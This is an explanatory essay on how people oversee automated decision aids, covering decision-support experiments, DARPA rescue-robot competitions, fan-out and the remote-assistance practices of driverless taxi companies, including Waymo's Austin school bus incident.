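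The proposal draws on studies of expert decision-making, in which experts typically use intuition to reach a few plausible explanations and then look for evidence for and against each one. Miller argues that a recommendation disrupts this process by fixing attention on one answer. He intends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. Deciding whether to send a team under an unstable slab could fit that description, but answering a stream of quick questions from several robots does not.

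He also asked an audience at a talk whether they would prefer a friend who gives an opinion and defends it, or one who comments on the listener's ideas. Only three of more than 100 people chose the first. What people say they want from a friend is a poor guide to what they do with software.

Kornowicz tested part of the proposal with 375 people recruited online in Germany. Each participant saw 20 characteristics of four real people, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that each person's income was above the median. The computer used a simple statistical model that was right for 15 of the 20 people in the sample. Participants received £3 and could earn up to £6 more for accurate estimates.

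He scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better. Someone who says 80% and is right scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The computer alone scored 0.178.

| Support from the computer | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per estimate | Reported workload (0 to 1) |
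|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 | 0.264 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 | 0.275 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 | 0.292 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 | 0.270 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 | 0.280 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, but the differences between the groups in accuracy and workload were not statistically significant. The differences in time were significant, and the three groups that could see evidence took about 10 to 16 seconds longer per estimate than the two that could not.

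The experiment found no difference, but it could have missed a small one. Kornowicz chose the number of participants to detect medium-sized effects, and each person made only four estimates, so individual scores varied a lot. Based on the averages and the spread of the scores, evaluative AI could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.01 better to 0.07 worse than no help. A large improvement in this task is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

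The participants' behaviour may explain the result. Only 63% of the evaluative group opened both kinds of evidence in every round. When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, 92% of those without help mentioned at least one of the person's characteristics, compared with 51% to 66% in the groups with help. People may have relied on the computer for some of the thinking even when it made no recommendation. A filter that chooses evidence can thus have some of the same effects as one that proposes an answer.

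Le and colleagues had a more favourable result in an experiment where participants classified house prices as low, medium or high using six features. Seeing evidence about several possible answers, with no recommendation, improved their decisions without taking more time. The studies differ in several ways that might matter. Le and colleagues showed some evidence automatically, used 12 tasks instead of four, and gave people fewer features to consider. Kornowicz's study also had no experts, although Miller designed the approach for people with relevant knowledge. The idea remains plausible, but expecting more accurate decisions is not yet a good reason to adopt it in a robot.

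### Professional users and newer forms of support

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang et al. (2024) compared two kinds of support for 32 professional pilots who had to decide whether and where to divert a flight. One recommended airports at the end of the decision process. The other, called continuous support, helped pilots gather and assess information throughout the flight. With continuous support, pilots thought more about factors missing from the system's data. When pilots had both kinds of support, they also decided faster, though the recommendations could interrupt their own reasoning.

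That experiment suggests using a robot's quiet periods to let the operator follow the search as it develops. The operator would then have some basis for judging a recommendation when it arrives, which someone who saw only the final query would lack. But the operator would have to pay attention between queries, and one reason for building such robots is to free that attention for other machines.

Language models can now filter data too, by summarising it in conversation. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a chat program that answered questions about factory data with an ordinary dashboard that showed the same data in charts and tables. The 134 participants, all of whom make decisions in industry, each used one of the two for three tasks of increasing complexity.

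The chat program reduced reported workload overall and saved time on easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as tasks became more complex. Neither interface was consistently more accurate. Participants did not prefer to rely on the chat program alone for later decisions. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining conversation with a visual overview and evidence that people can verify. With such an interface, a robot operator could ask "what is in room four?" and still see the map and the pictures the answer is based on.

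### From the laboratory to real operations

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments in the Berlin meta-analysis. Three experiments used experts, and one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but three experiments are too few to rule out an effect. The icing studies show that trained pilots can make serious errors with a faulty aid, but not how rescuers would perform after a year with the same robot, when they might have learned its weaknesses or stopped looking for them.

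Aids also fail much more often in the laboratory than most services would accept. The icing aid was wrong about three times in ten, and participants soon learn to expect mistakes from such an aid. If a deployed filter is wrong once in 500 cases, its operators may work for weeks without seeing an error and check even less than participants do. Experiments may therefore overestimate the total number of errors an aid causes but underestimate the chance that an operator misses any particular mistake by the aid.

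Rare failures are hard to study because only the first one is a real surprise, so each participant provides a single useful observation. Suppose six of nine people miss the failure with one display and three of nine miss it with another. If the displays were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. Much larger groups of trained operators would solve this, but few services can spare them.

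The stakes are also low. A participant who makes a poor estimate loses part of a £6 bonus, and a pilot who stalls a simulator is unharmed. Real danger could make operators check more carefully, or leave them less time and attention for checking. An hour-long experiment can't show which effect is stronger at the end of a twelve-hour shift in a disaster zone.

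## Field trials in rescue: one supervisor, medics and teams of robots

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has run two large field competitions for rescue robots. In the Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, one person checked the objects that a team of robots reported. In the Triage Challenge, which ended in November 2026, the robots sent their findings to medics, and nobody on the robots' team could correct the findings first.

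### How many robots one person can serve

Engineers call the number of robots that one person can serve "fan-out". Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University set out the idea in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops too low. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the performance back up. The person can serve other robots during the neglect time, so:

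fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a search robot explores for four minutes before it needs help, and each interaction takes 40 seconds. The fan-out is 240/40 + 1 = 7. If the operator also needs 20 seconds to recall where the robot is and what it was doing, the interaction takes 60 seconds and the fan-out drops to 5.

These figures are upper limits because they hold only if the robots request help in turn. If the seven robots in the example request help at random moments, the operator takes about a minute on average to get to each request. With four robots, the average wait is about 20 seconds. A rescue service that cares about delay should therefore give an operator fewer robots than the formula allows.

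Jacob Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues extended the idea in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005) by measuring how well people could manage a robot while doing a second task. They used the results to predict how a team of robots would perform. The predictions assume that the robots work independently. That assumption fails when two robots meet in a narrow passage, because the operator has to deal with both at once.

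A less accurate filter lowers fan-out too. If each robot also sends two false sightings in every four-minute cycle, and the operator spends 20 seconds on each, the total interaction time doubles to 80 seconds and the fan-out falls from 7 to 4. But automation bias can raise fan-out and be mistaken for efficiency. An operator who accepts every sighting after a glance has a very short interaction time, so the formula gives a high fan-out.

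### The Subterranean Challenge: a person checks each find

In the Subterranean Challenge, robots searched underground spaces for objects that people might leave behind or that might indicate a survivor. The early rounds used separate tunnel, urban and cave courses, and the final combined all three. Communications of the ACM lists fog, rock falls, stairs and muddy rails among the obstacles in the final.

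Defense News' *The trouble when military robots go underground* (2020) describes the urban round, held beneath an unfinished nuclear power plant in Washington State. The robots looked for up to 20 objects, including mobile phones, red backpacks, carbon dioxide gas, and manikins that were heated to body temperature and played a recording. Each team had one human supervisor, who could take remote control, but the robots otherwise navigated mostly by themselves. Thick concrete and earth blocked radio signals, so maintaining contact with the robots was a large part of the problem.

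To score a point, a team had to report the right type of object within five metres of its true position. DARPA limited the number of reports, so a team could not submit everything its software detected. The supervisor therefore had a useful role in checking what the filter let through.

CERBERUS, the international team that won the final, relied mainly on four-legged robots. Suppose one of them passes a red backpack. The robot's software recognises the shape in a camera image, locates the object on the robot's map, and sends a report when the radio link allows. The interface shows the supervisor the image, the proposed type of object and its position. The supervisor can submit the report to DARPA if the picture shows a backpack, correct the label if it shows a red fire extinguisher, or reject the report if it shows a patch of painted wall.

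The reported position is harder to check than the label. A robot estimates its own location as it moves, and small errors add up over hundreds of metres, so the position can be six metres out even when the picture is clear. A supervisor can catch this error only by comparing the report with other evidence, such as a second robot's map of the same passage.

CERBERUS and the Australian team CSIRO Data61 each found 23 of the 40 objects in the final, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break. The scores alone are not enough to determine why even the best teams missed 17 objects. The robots may never have reached an object, the filtering software may have failed to recognise it, or the supervisor may have mistakenly rejected a correct report.

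### Scheduling the supervisor's own work

The supervisor also had to start the robots, monitor their condition, recover any that got stuck, and decide where to send the next one. CoSTAR, a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, built a software assistant called Copilot to organise this work. Marcel Kaufmann and colleagues describe it in *Copilot MIKE* (2021).

Copilot keeps a list of a mission's tasks and schedules them according to which must come first and which are more urgent. For example, a robot's sensors have to be checked before it is launched, and a robot that has lost contact may need attention before a routine check elsewhere. Copilot does some tasks itself and presents others to the supervisor. It also monitors whether each task has succeeded, so the supervisor does not have to remember to check.

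In fan-out terms, Copilot mainly cuts the time the supervisor spends between interactions on remembering, planning and switching screens. A later paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022), describes an interface modelled on strategy video games, which puts the robots, the map and the tasks in one place. The team thought separate applications and manual checklists had taken up time the supervisor could have spent on exploration.

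Scheduling is also a kind of filtering. If the assistant puts a stuck robot ahead of five unread sightings, the supervisor looks at the sightings later or not at all. That order may well be right, since a stuck robot can't search, but it depends on priorities the developers chose beforehand.

The competition did not isolate Copilot's effect. CoSTAR won the urban round in 2020 and finished fifth in the final, but both results depended on hardware, radio links and luck as well as on the supervisor's workload. The clearest lesson is that better detection on the robot was worth as much to a team as a faster interface, because each false report used up one of a limited number of scoring attempts and some of the only supervisor's time.

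### The Triage Challenge: medics become the operators

Triage means sorting injured people by how urgently they need treatment. In the Triage Challenge, teams used drones and ground robots to find and sort casualties in the first minutes after a disaster or attack. According to DARPA (2025), medics and robot teams first worked together at the competition's second annual event, in 2025. In the final, robot teams had to work with medics to win the main prize of $1.5 million.

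DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) divide the final into two parts. The first consisted of four tests, called gates, without medics:

- In Gate 1, robots had 15 minutes to find casualties.
- Gate 2 gave them the casualties' positions and five minutes to sort them by urgency.
- In Gate 3, they had to identify injuries, judge how alert each person was, and set a priority for evacuation.
- Gate 4 tested whether they could measure heart rate to within five beats a minute and breathing to within three breaths a minute, without touching anyone.

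The four best teams from the gates could go on to the human-machine teaming rounds, provided they had a working interface for medics and had operated autonomously for at least 60% of each run through the first three gates. Each team had two daytime and two night-time runs. DARPA added each team's best day score to its best night score, and the top two teams then had one run each in a championship.

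In a teaming run, the drones started first. Medics could enter after ten minutes, and from that moment the condition of the simulated casualties could change. Treatment stabilised each casualty with a life-threatening injury only if it came within a set time.

The robots' software had to do all the sorting, because team members could not mark a suspicious area in an image, take a photograph, or confirm or reject a category that the software proposed. In the Subterranean Challenge, such review was the supervisor's main contribution. In these trials, the medic in the field was the first person who could question a finding, usually while deciding whom to run to.

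DARPA only deducted points when crew members took over the steering, and its rules count pointing a sensor as navigation. A pilot could therefore fly a drone to a promising doorway and aim its camera inside, but the software had to recognise any person there. In the teaming rounds, the crew could also see the map of casualties while they steered. Their judgement could affect which people the filter had a chance to find, but could not change the filter's decisions.

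The final did not test high fan-out either. A team could have ten active robots and six crew members in a teaming run, and every robot under manual control needed its own operator. A team with five robots could have had more crew members than robots, though some of the crew served as safety officers or changed batteries.

### From a drone image to a pin on the map

RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won. Tucker (2026), writing for the university, describes an exercise the previous summer in which the team used two drones and three four-legged robots. The exercise simulated a 13-vehicle pile-up with two dozen victims, most of them volunteers in make-up.

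The drones search open ground with colour and thermal cameras. Derek Paley, the team's leader, explained in WTOP's *U.Md.’s robot dog ‘Spot’ may soon be first on scene* (2025) that the drones combine their images into a map of the casualties' locations. The ground robots then go to each person to collect information that a drone cannot. They also search buildings, basements and vehicles.

A ground robot can use a language model to talk to a casualty. In the exercise, one told a bloodied victim to move their arms so it could check for mobility. The reply, or the lack of one, is evidence of how alert the person is. The competition rules class a casualty as unresponsive if they don't speak after two spoken prompts and don't move their limbs.

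Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) explains how the robot measures the pulse with a camera on its arm. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin on the forehead and cheeks, too faintly for a person to notice. The software records the colour over several seconds and looks for the frequency at which it repeats. A change that repeats 1.5 times a second indicates a pulse of 90 beats per minute. A separate 3D camera tracks the chest to count breaths. RoboScout also won the competition's prize for the most accurate vital signs.

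An inference engine then combines observations from the drones and ground robots to assess a person's injuries roughly as a first responder would, according to Maryland Today's *Robots to the Rescue*. Herschbach (2026) quotes Paley as saying that the engine uses historical as well as live data and can infer conditions that the sensors cannot observe directly. Infobae reports that the team trained its models on more than 4,000 colour images and 1,000 thermal and 3D images of injured people, and that the part of the system that sets evacuation priorities uses statistics from real trauma cases.

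The medic sees the result as a coloured pin on a map. Red means high need, yellow means lower need and black means dead. DARPA required every medic interface to show at least the casualty's location, whether the case was urgent, and any severe bleeding or trouble breathing. Medics could carry the interface on a phone fixed to the chest. A RoboScout ground robot that finds a critically injured person can also shout for a medic.

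In the summer exercise, the paramedic James Martin studied his tablet from the sidelines while the robots worked. The first pin he described was yellow and had no images yet. Then a red one appeared, with notes that the casualty was bleeding heavily, had lost a limb, and was not speaking or moving. Martin sent his partner to casualty 22 and took casualty 1 himself just before the two of them ran in.

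That exchange shows that the medics needed to read very little to divide the work, and that a pin's colour can arrive before the picture that would let a medic check it. Aghion and Tirole would call the picture hard information. Martin said afterwards that the assessments and live pictures were "game-changing", and he believed one manikin with a groin wound would not have survived without the early attention. His 19 years in the job give his opinion some weight, but he gave it at a demonstration the developers had arranged.

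In this arrangement, the medic is the operator and the inference engine is the main filter. The medic also carries out the decision by treating the casualty, so the final tested how well people act on filtered information, but not how well a robot carries out an operator's decision. DARPA allowed teams to feed the medics' updates back into their systems, which could then send a robot to look again at a doubtful case.

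### What the competition rewarded

The rules give the score for a teaming run as a weighted sum of five parts.

| Part of the score | Weight | What earned points |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties treated | 20% | Medics reaching severely injured people in time |
| Rapid location | 25% | Early, accurate reports of where casualties were |
| Rapid triage | 25% | Early, accurate first classification |
| Evacuation priority | 15% | Correct priority after assessment and treatment |
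| Evacuation selection | 15% | Filling the first vehicles with the most urgent cases |

Infobae reports that DARPA gave RoboScout the prize for saving the most lives with humans and machines together, but treating people in time made up only a fifth of the basic score. A team could earn 15 more points by running autonomously for at least 60% of the time, as many as for treating three-quarters of the severely injured. That weighting makes sense for a competition meant to advance robotics, but a higher score does not necessarily mean that more patients survived.

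The location score rewards a find for every moment from the report until the end of the scoring period. Suppose there are ten casualties and a robot reports one of them five minutes into a 25-minute run. That find counts for the remaining 20 minutes and adds 2 points to the total. A false report at the same moment subtracts 1 point, because DARPA gave false alarms half the weight of real finds. Ignoring the limit on the number of reports, it pays to report a possible casualty whenever the chance that it is real exceeds one in three:

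2*p* − 1 × (1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* > 1/3

The right threshold for medics could be quite different. A false pin beside the ambulance wastes a few seconds, while one on the third floor of a damaged building could take a medic away from a bleeding patient for several minutes. The robots' software could account for this, but the location score gave teams no direct reason to do so.

The triage score has a similar limitation. A robot loses the same number of points whether it classes a person with severe bleeding as stable or a stable person as bleeding, although the first mistake may be fatal and the second wastes a medic's time. This difference could change the number of people treated, and therefore the score, only if a medic then arrived too late.

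### Everyone found, against about half

Two press accounts of an Ars Technica article, UA.News' *W USA zespół uniwersytecki wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie agencji obronnej* and one from Infobae, report that RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while medics working without robots as a baseline found about half. One daytime scenario, a tornado at an open-air market, had 54 casualties. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, describes some as trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, and others as slumped in cars or wandering about asking for help.

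A gap this large is probably not just chance, and the medics' limited time is a reason to expect one. Two medics have 15 minutes each between their entry and the end of the run, or about 33 seconds for each of the 54 people. That would barely be enough to reach everyone, even without treating anybody. Robots that search for ten minutes beforehand remove much of that work.

How far the result favours robots depends on how DARPA ran the baseline, which neither account explains, and the competition rules don't describe a round for medics alone. If the unaided medics had the same 15 minutes, the comparison includes the robots' ten-minute head start, which would be fair if a real service could launch drones while its ambulances were still on the way. If they had the full 25 minutes, the result would be more impressive. It also matters whether the casualties were equally well hidden and whether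 the same medics did both runs, since anyone who had already searched the course would know where to look.

A robot can find a casualty whom no medic reaches in time, so comparing the number of people treated would be more useful to a rescue service than comparing the number found. The press accounts don't give the number treated for either the winning team or the baseline.

RoboScout also relied heavily on its crew. Both accounts report manual control for nearly 40% of each run, which Infobae notes was just under the limit for the autonomy bonus. The rules counted manual control as the time crew members spent inside a marked zone around the controls. This doesn't show how much of the search people did by hand. If one pilot steered one of five robots for 40% of a run, people drove for only 8% of the robots' combined time, compared with 40% if pilots steered all five. The figure also doesn't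 show how much help the robots needed, because teams had a strong incentive to use almost all the manual time they could without losing the 15-point bonus.

The final supports the claim that a well-staffed robot team can greatly help medics find people in a staged disaster. It did not compare the winning system with a simpler one, such as a drone that sends the medics a plain aerial photograph. It therefore does not support the broader claim of DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, who said, in Herschbach's account, that the agency had "decisively proven" that teams of humans and machines outperform every other approach.

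That comparison would help to separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the extra searchers. One group of medics could receive every location the robots found, all in the same colour. A second group could receive the same locations with the triage colours, and a third could also see the pictures. The difference between the first two groups would show what the ranking adds. The gates measured the software's accuracy on its own, but they could not show what medics did with its reports.

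### When a pin has the wrong colour

Neither press account reports how often RoboScout's pins had the wrong colour or what the medics did about it. Such errors could leave urgent casualties without help. In an invented example, two medics have 15 minutes to help 54 casualties, 12 of them urgent. The robots mark nine of the urgent casualties red and three yellow, and they also mark six of the other 42 red. At two minutes per casualty, the medics spend all their time on the 15 red pins and never reach the three urgent casualties marked yellow.

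The medics would discover some of the false alarms when they arrived at a red pin and found somebody with a minor injury. They would not see the three omissions unless they happened to pass them on the way. A medic has to walk to a yellow pin to check it, whereas the students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment only had to look at a gauge.

A black pin that wrongly marks a casualty as dead is even harder to catch. The rules class a casualty as dead if the chest does not rise and fall and the person does not respond. A robot at least two metres away could miss shallow breathing under a coat. A medic with ten red pins has good reason to leave the black ones for last, so the casualty could die before anyone discovers the mistake.

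UA.News reports that the RoboScout team identified three casualties who seemed stable at first but were deteriorating from internal bleeding. A single early assessment would probably have given them a low evacuation priority. The rules let teams revise a casualty's priority during a run and scored only the last version, which rewarded teams for reassessing casualties. But these three cases do not show how many similar ones a system would miss.

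The competition also supplied information that would not be available in a real disaster. A team's software could request the locations of casualties who had died since the start of the run, so that robots and medics need not spend time on them. Medics had at least an hour with each team to learn its interface, which is enough time to learn what the colours mean but not when they tend to be wrong.

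The injuries were simulated. Infobae reports that around 500 trained volunteers played the casualties, and that the organisers warmed the fake blood so that it would cool on the ground like real blood and look right to a thermal camera. But a healthy volunteer's heart does not behave like that of someone who has lost two litres of blood, and the software may also have learned features of the make-up. Jeremy Pamplin, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that the teams' models still needed tests on data from real trauma patients, because the teams had trained them mainly in simulated conditions.

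Each finalist had at most five teaming runs, and only its best day run, best night run and championship run affected its final placing. A rescue service would want to know about the worse runs too, although counting only the better of two is reasonable in sport.

### Software that matches a medic's own judgement

A medic may also disagree with a pin because the software has different priorities. Two experienced medics can choose differently among the same casualties, for example because one gives more weight to certainty of survival and the other to severity of injury. There may then be no agreed right answer to score the software against.

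DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, took up this problem. It gave trusted medical decision-makers difficult triage scenarios and described the judgement behind their choices by a few attributes. Researchers then ran software through the same scenarios and compared its choices with the humans'. They measured trust by whether an expert who had seen how a decision-maker handled the casualties would be willing to delegate such decisions to it.

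*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the programme, tested the software side of this idea. It used 62 triage scenarios labelled with six attributes, including fairness and the belief that some people deserve help more than others. The researchers instructed several language models to decide according to a given attribute and measured how well the models' choices matched the labels. The instructions could shift the models' decisions in the intended direction. The experiment did not test whether medics would delegate decisions to the models or whether more patients would survive if they did.

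Matching a robot team's software to a medic's judgment would let the medic give a standing instruction, such as whom to visit first, and expect the robots to apply it as he or she would. But it also removes a possible check, because software that shares a medic's tendency to overlook quiet patients will not correct it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer agreement also gives the medic less reason to investigate, which is sensible only if the evidence is sound. For example, if a robot has missed the blood under a casualty's coat, software with exactly the medic's priorities will still send help to somebody else.

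## Driverless taxis that ask remote staff for answers

Driverless taxis in ordinary traffic send questions to remote staff every day, on a far larger scale than in any rescue trial. The leading American service belongs to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. When the software has low confidence in its reading of a scene, it can send a question to a human operator, who may be across the Pacific. Waymo calls these operators remote assistance agents.

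### From the car's question to the agent's answer

Waymo gave its fullest account of the arrangement in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), who had asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars but answer requests from the cars' software. The software sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, and it may do so even if it could confidently go ahead. The system then finds a free agent certified for that type of question.

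The agent receives live and recorded views from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional map of what its sensors detect, according to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. The easiest requests are checks on whether a car is occupied or clean. Others are yes-or-no questions about the scene, such as whether a school bus has its signals on. In harder cases, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle.

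An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the agent's thinking time. The software stays in control of the car while it waits, and Waymo says the software settles the vast majority of questions before any agent replies. If an answer arrives in time, the software can use or reject it. The agent then returns to a common pool to wait for the next car.

In one example from Waymo, an agent proposed a path, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

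Agents need a separate certificate for each type of request. Waymo measures agents on correctness and handling time, which could conflict when a scene needs a second look. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses the certificate and has to retrain.

A senior team in the United States deals with crashes and the police. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, the team also has a tool that can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

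### Advice that the car can reject

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the agents' answers as advice that its system can "use or reject". The software treats an answer as one more piece of evidence, much as the robot did in Fong, Thorpe and Baur's collaborative control. The Darmstadt search robot, by contrast, carries out whatever the operator decides.

The difference matters most when the agent suggests a path, because the car can keep checking the path against its own sensors and reject it if something is in the way. An agent who draws a path through a cyclist will cause a collision only if the sensors also miss the cyclist.

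Answers to questions of fact are harder for the software to check. If it asked because its own reading was doubtful, it has little to test the answer against. This leaves it in the position of the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. If the software nearly always follows such answers, the agent has the real authority, and calling the answers "advice" is misleading. Waymo could settle whether this happens by publishing how often its cars reject an answer, and for which types of question, but it has not.

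Motional, another of the seven companies, uses something close to Petersen and von Stryk's confirmation query. Its car stops and sends the agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or replace it with another, such as two lane changes to get around a crowded pick-up area. The software still will not carry out the chosen plan if it detects a danger.

### Tesla's commands and remote driving

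Tesla has run a driverless ride service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. It told Markey in a letter dated 26 March 2026 that its remote operators watch a queue of requests from cars and riders, that internal software assigns each operator to a car, and that operators cannot connect to cars at will.

Once connected, Tesla's remote operators have more power than Waymo's agents. They can advise the car, change its path or destination, lock and unlock its doors, restart its systems, and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. They can also drive it, but they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and it can then go no faster than 10 mph. Tesla calls remote driving a rare last resort but does not say how often it happens.

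Tesla's service therefore includes remote driving, which Waymo says it has never used. Remote driving can move a car that would otherwise block a junction until someone arrived, but it makes the quality of the radio link much more important. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, a delay that is dangerous for remote driving according to some research. Tesla says its system checks the connection before it accepts commands, but it gave the senator no figures for delay.

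### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. Roughly half the agents worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Each agent sees only the cars that request help, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the agents as "overseeing" the fleet.

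These figures give about 43 cars per agent, a fan-out far higher than in any of the rescue trials. This is feasible only because the cars can go a long time without an answer.

The fleet has since grown. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts it at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas in October 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, nearly as many as the 400,000 a week that Waymo reported for the whole country in February.

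The February count of agents appears to be the latest Waymo has published. If Waymo still had 70 on duty in October, each would have served about 57 to 64 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) gives a target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, that fleet would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per car, because its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves.

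### What the Senate investigation found

Markey opened his investigation on 3 February 2026 by sending 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His staff published the findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The most important is that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars need help from remote staff.

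Waymo told Senator Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but that the figures are trade secrets. It also argued that a raw count would be a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because the software resolves most requests by itself. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the car's driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would exclude the requests that made no difference.

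The staffing figures set only a very loose upper limit on how many answers the agents give. If each answer took 30 seconds and all 70 agents answered around the clock, they could give about 1.4 million answers a week, or 3.5 for each of Waymo's 400,000 rides. If they spent only 3% of their time answering, they would give about one answer for every ten rides. Both rates fit what Waymo has disclosed, though they would describe very different services.

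Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its cars became better at getting around obstacles, but Motional did not give the total number of sessions, so it is unclear whether the cars ask for help less often. Motional also said that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss. Waymo, Tesla and May Mobility did not say whether they had had any such incidents, and Waymo and May Mobility said the information was confidential.

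The letters also show very different working conditions. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour shifts for the staff who assist Aurora's driverless trucks. May Mobility's staff work shifts of less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. No federal standard defines an acceptable schedule, although laboratory research gives good reason to worry about people who wait for rare events.

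Some of the investigation's other criticisms are weaker. Markey's staff argue that Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines increases delay. A message between a car and an agent there takes a median of 250 milliseconds one way, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. But an answer takes several seconds in total, so another tenth of a second hardly matters to a car that is standing still. The staff cite 300 milliseconds as a dangerous delay, but that figure comes from research on remote driving, and they acknowledge that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

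The investigation also found that Waymo was the only company where a substantial share of remote staff had no US driving licence. Waymo requires its agents in the Philippines to hold a Philippine licence and trains them in local American road rules. Whether that is enough depends on the question. Any careful person can tell whether a traffic cone blocks a lane, but saying what a driver must do near a school bus requires knowledge of American law.

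Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate these practices. His office said he was also preparing legislation on where remote staff work, their qualifications, communication delays and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one wrong answer in some detail. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms (folding stop signs) were extended from the driver's side. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop.

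An empty Waymo car coming toward the school bus was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the next lane then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed the bus, an agent in Novi replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

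The NTSB has established that the car stopped correctly, that the agent answered wrongly, and that the car then passed the bus. It has not said what the agent was shown, how long the agent looked, or whether "can't tell" was a possible answer. The flashing lights could have been in view or hidden by another vehicle. The question also combined two others, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off.

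The reason for the request is uncertain too. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted it. The NTSB gives the order of events but does not claim that the cars caused the request. If the cars did lower the software's confidence in its first reading, other drivers' lawbreaking helped to reverse a correct decision.

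Markey's staff ask whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the agent an outdated picture. The agent probably had a licence, since they worked in Michigan and the staff's concern about licences is with agents overseas. A delay of a fraction of a second probably doesn't explain the mistake either, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. A recorded view from a few seconds earlier could have misled the agent more easily, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

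The agent was not solely responsible for the failure. Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, and Waymo had identified a fault in the software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then moved off before its signals had ended. Waymo said it had finished installing a remedy in November 2025, about two months before the Austin car passed the bus.

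Later events suggest that the problem went well beyond one answer. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB has examined another case in Austin, from 25 March 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the software fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that this inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the fix.

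Neither agency has said how many of these cases involved a remote agent. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The NTSB had expected its investigation of the January case to take 12 to 14 months, and had not determined a probable cause by September.

### When the answer conflicts with the sensors

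Markey's staff conclude that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's software indeed did not reject this answer. But Waymo specifically promises that the car will refuse an unsafe path, and the road ahead may well have been clear. The error was a false statement about the bus, which a check for obstacles cannot catch.

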